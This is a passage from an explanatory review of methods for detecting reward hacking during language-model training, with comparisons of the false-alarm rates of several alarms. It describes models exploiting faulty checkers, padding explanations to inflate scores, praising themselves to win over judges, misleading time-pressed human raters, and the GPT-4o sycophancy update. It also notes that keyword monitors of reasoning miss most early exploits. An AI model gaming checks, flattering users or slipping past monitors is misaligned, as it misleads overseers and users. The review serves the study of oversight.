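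A larger share of alarms would be false if hacking were rarer. If only 1% of transitions involved hacking and the model's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 36 would be correct.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test sets. About a quarter of the transitions came from DPO and supervised settings where no reward hacking occurred, which makes it easy for the model to score well by telling the settings apart.

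The most influential input was the first judge's current rating, and a low proxy reward also predicted hacking. Noise in the scores would alone produce both patterns. A rating that is high by luck tends to fall next time, and a proxy reward that is low by luck tends to rise. Together, these changes produce the reward hacking label, so the model may be partly predicting a return to the average. The model also requires the judges' ratings as inputs, so it can help developers choose which prompts to audit again, but it doesn't show whether they can skip the audit.

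### Exploits that are still rare

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to detect an exploit before it becomes common enough to see. With sampling alone, it would take about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit whose probability is one in a million. EleutherAI instead made a model start its reasoning in ways that tend to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to start that way by itself.

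To obtain these openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, and then let the copy reason before answering. The estimated rate is the average of

E × p(y) / q(y)

over many attempts, where y is the opening, E is 1 if the finished response contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of the opening under the original model and the copy. Suppose the copy produces an opening once in a hundred responses and the original would produce it once in a million. Each exploit that follows counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

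One method for estimating how often a model exploits loopholes was tested on GPT-OSS-20b, a reasoning model, using programming problems whose checkers had known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them through supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, about three responses in ten thousand contained an exploit, but the method estimated three in a billion. At step 44, it estimated 1.2% when the true rate was 6.6%. The estimates came close to the true rate only once exploits were common enough for ordinary sampling to find them.

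Searching the reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass" missed most early exploits. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploiting responses contained no such words, because incorrect code had passed a faulty checker by accident. By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. A monitor that searches reasoning for signs of intent could therefore miss an exploit when it would be easiest to stop.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Six types of exploit eventually exceeded 10% of responses, and ten other cases did not. After two or three checkpoints, the trend separated the two groups completely, with an AUC of 1.00. But only two of the ten cases came from the same training as the successful exploits. Most came from a model trained on ordinary maths and code, which is easy to tell from one trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the result promising but inconclusive. The method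 also requires a list of exploits to look for and a checker that recognises each of them.

### Hacking that looks like success

The hardest exploits to detect are those that improve the evidence a developer relies on. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, this happened even with an exact measure. When asked to explain decisions made by real access policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations found nearly all the relevant features (recall 0.965) but also cited many irrelevant ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was still the highest of any model at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The intervals overlapped, so the ranking could be chance, but a developer who compared only F1 scores would have had no reason to reject the padding model, whereas one who checked precision separately would have seen the problem.

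An exploit can also raise a benchmark score. In CHERRL, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while the policy from the clean run scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored the same style that the planted bias rewarded.

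People can also mistake convincing answers for correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The tasks were questions about long texts and programming problems, for which the researchers knew the right answers. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. Other researchers later reported serious bugs in the training setup and could not reproduce the effect after correcting one of the experiments. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, but audits still have to guard against the possibility that auditors working under time pressure share the weaknesses of the labellers whose choices trained the reward model.

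OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a less controlled example. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations looked good and that users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

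The account of this case focuses on the checks before release and doesn't directly address reward curves. It shows that when users' approval influences both the reward and the tests, many favourable measurements can be weaker evidence than a few informal complaints. A latent-outlier detector might detect this kind of change in style, but it couldn't determine whether the new style was worse. According to Moya and colleagues' propositions, no alarm based on the training record is guaranteed to detect wrong answers that look exactly like right ones, and none of these experiments overcomes that limit.

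### The false alarms still to be counted

Most of these studies report how often an alarm caught hacking, but fewer tested it on enough cases without hacking to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

| Alarm | Training | Hacking caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abahana's prediction model | Mostly PPO with a learned reward model | 30 of 38 transitions | 150 of 538 transitions |
| Wang and colleagues' detection agent | GRPO with a language-model judge | 6 of 6 runs | No clean runs in the comparison |
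| EleutherAI's trend | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 6 exploit types | 0 of 10 cases |
| Number of cited features rising beyond its initial range (Arunkumar and colleagues) | REINFORCE with various verifiers | 3 of 3 padded runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| Final proxy reward of at least 0.95 (same runs) | REINFORCE with various verifiers | 3 of 3 padded runs | 4 of 12 runs |

The last row is only an illustration, because the threshold was applied to the published results after the fact. It uses only the final reward, not how the reward changed during training. The hit rate isn't enough to judge the threshold, because it catches every padded run but also flags a third of the others, including the run with the language-model judge, which went well.

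A warning sign that raises no false alarms in ten cases without reward hacking could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes 59 such cases in a row without a false alarm.

None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate for the shape of the reward curve in audited PPO runs. Abahana's data come closest in algorithm and type of reward, but 31 transitions between checkpoints, spread over 12 settings, are far too few to define a jump and a plateau, let alone to count how often clean runs have the same shape.
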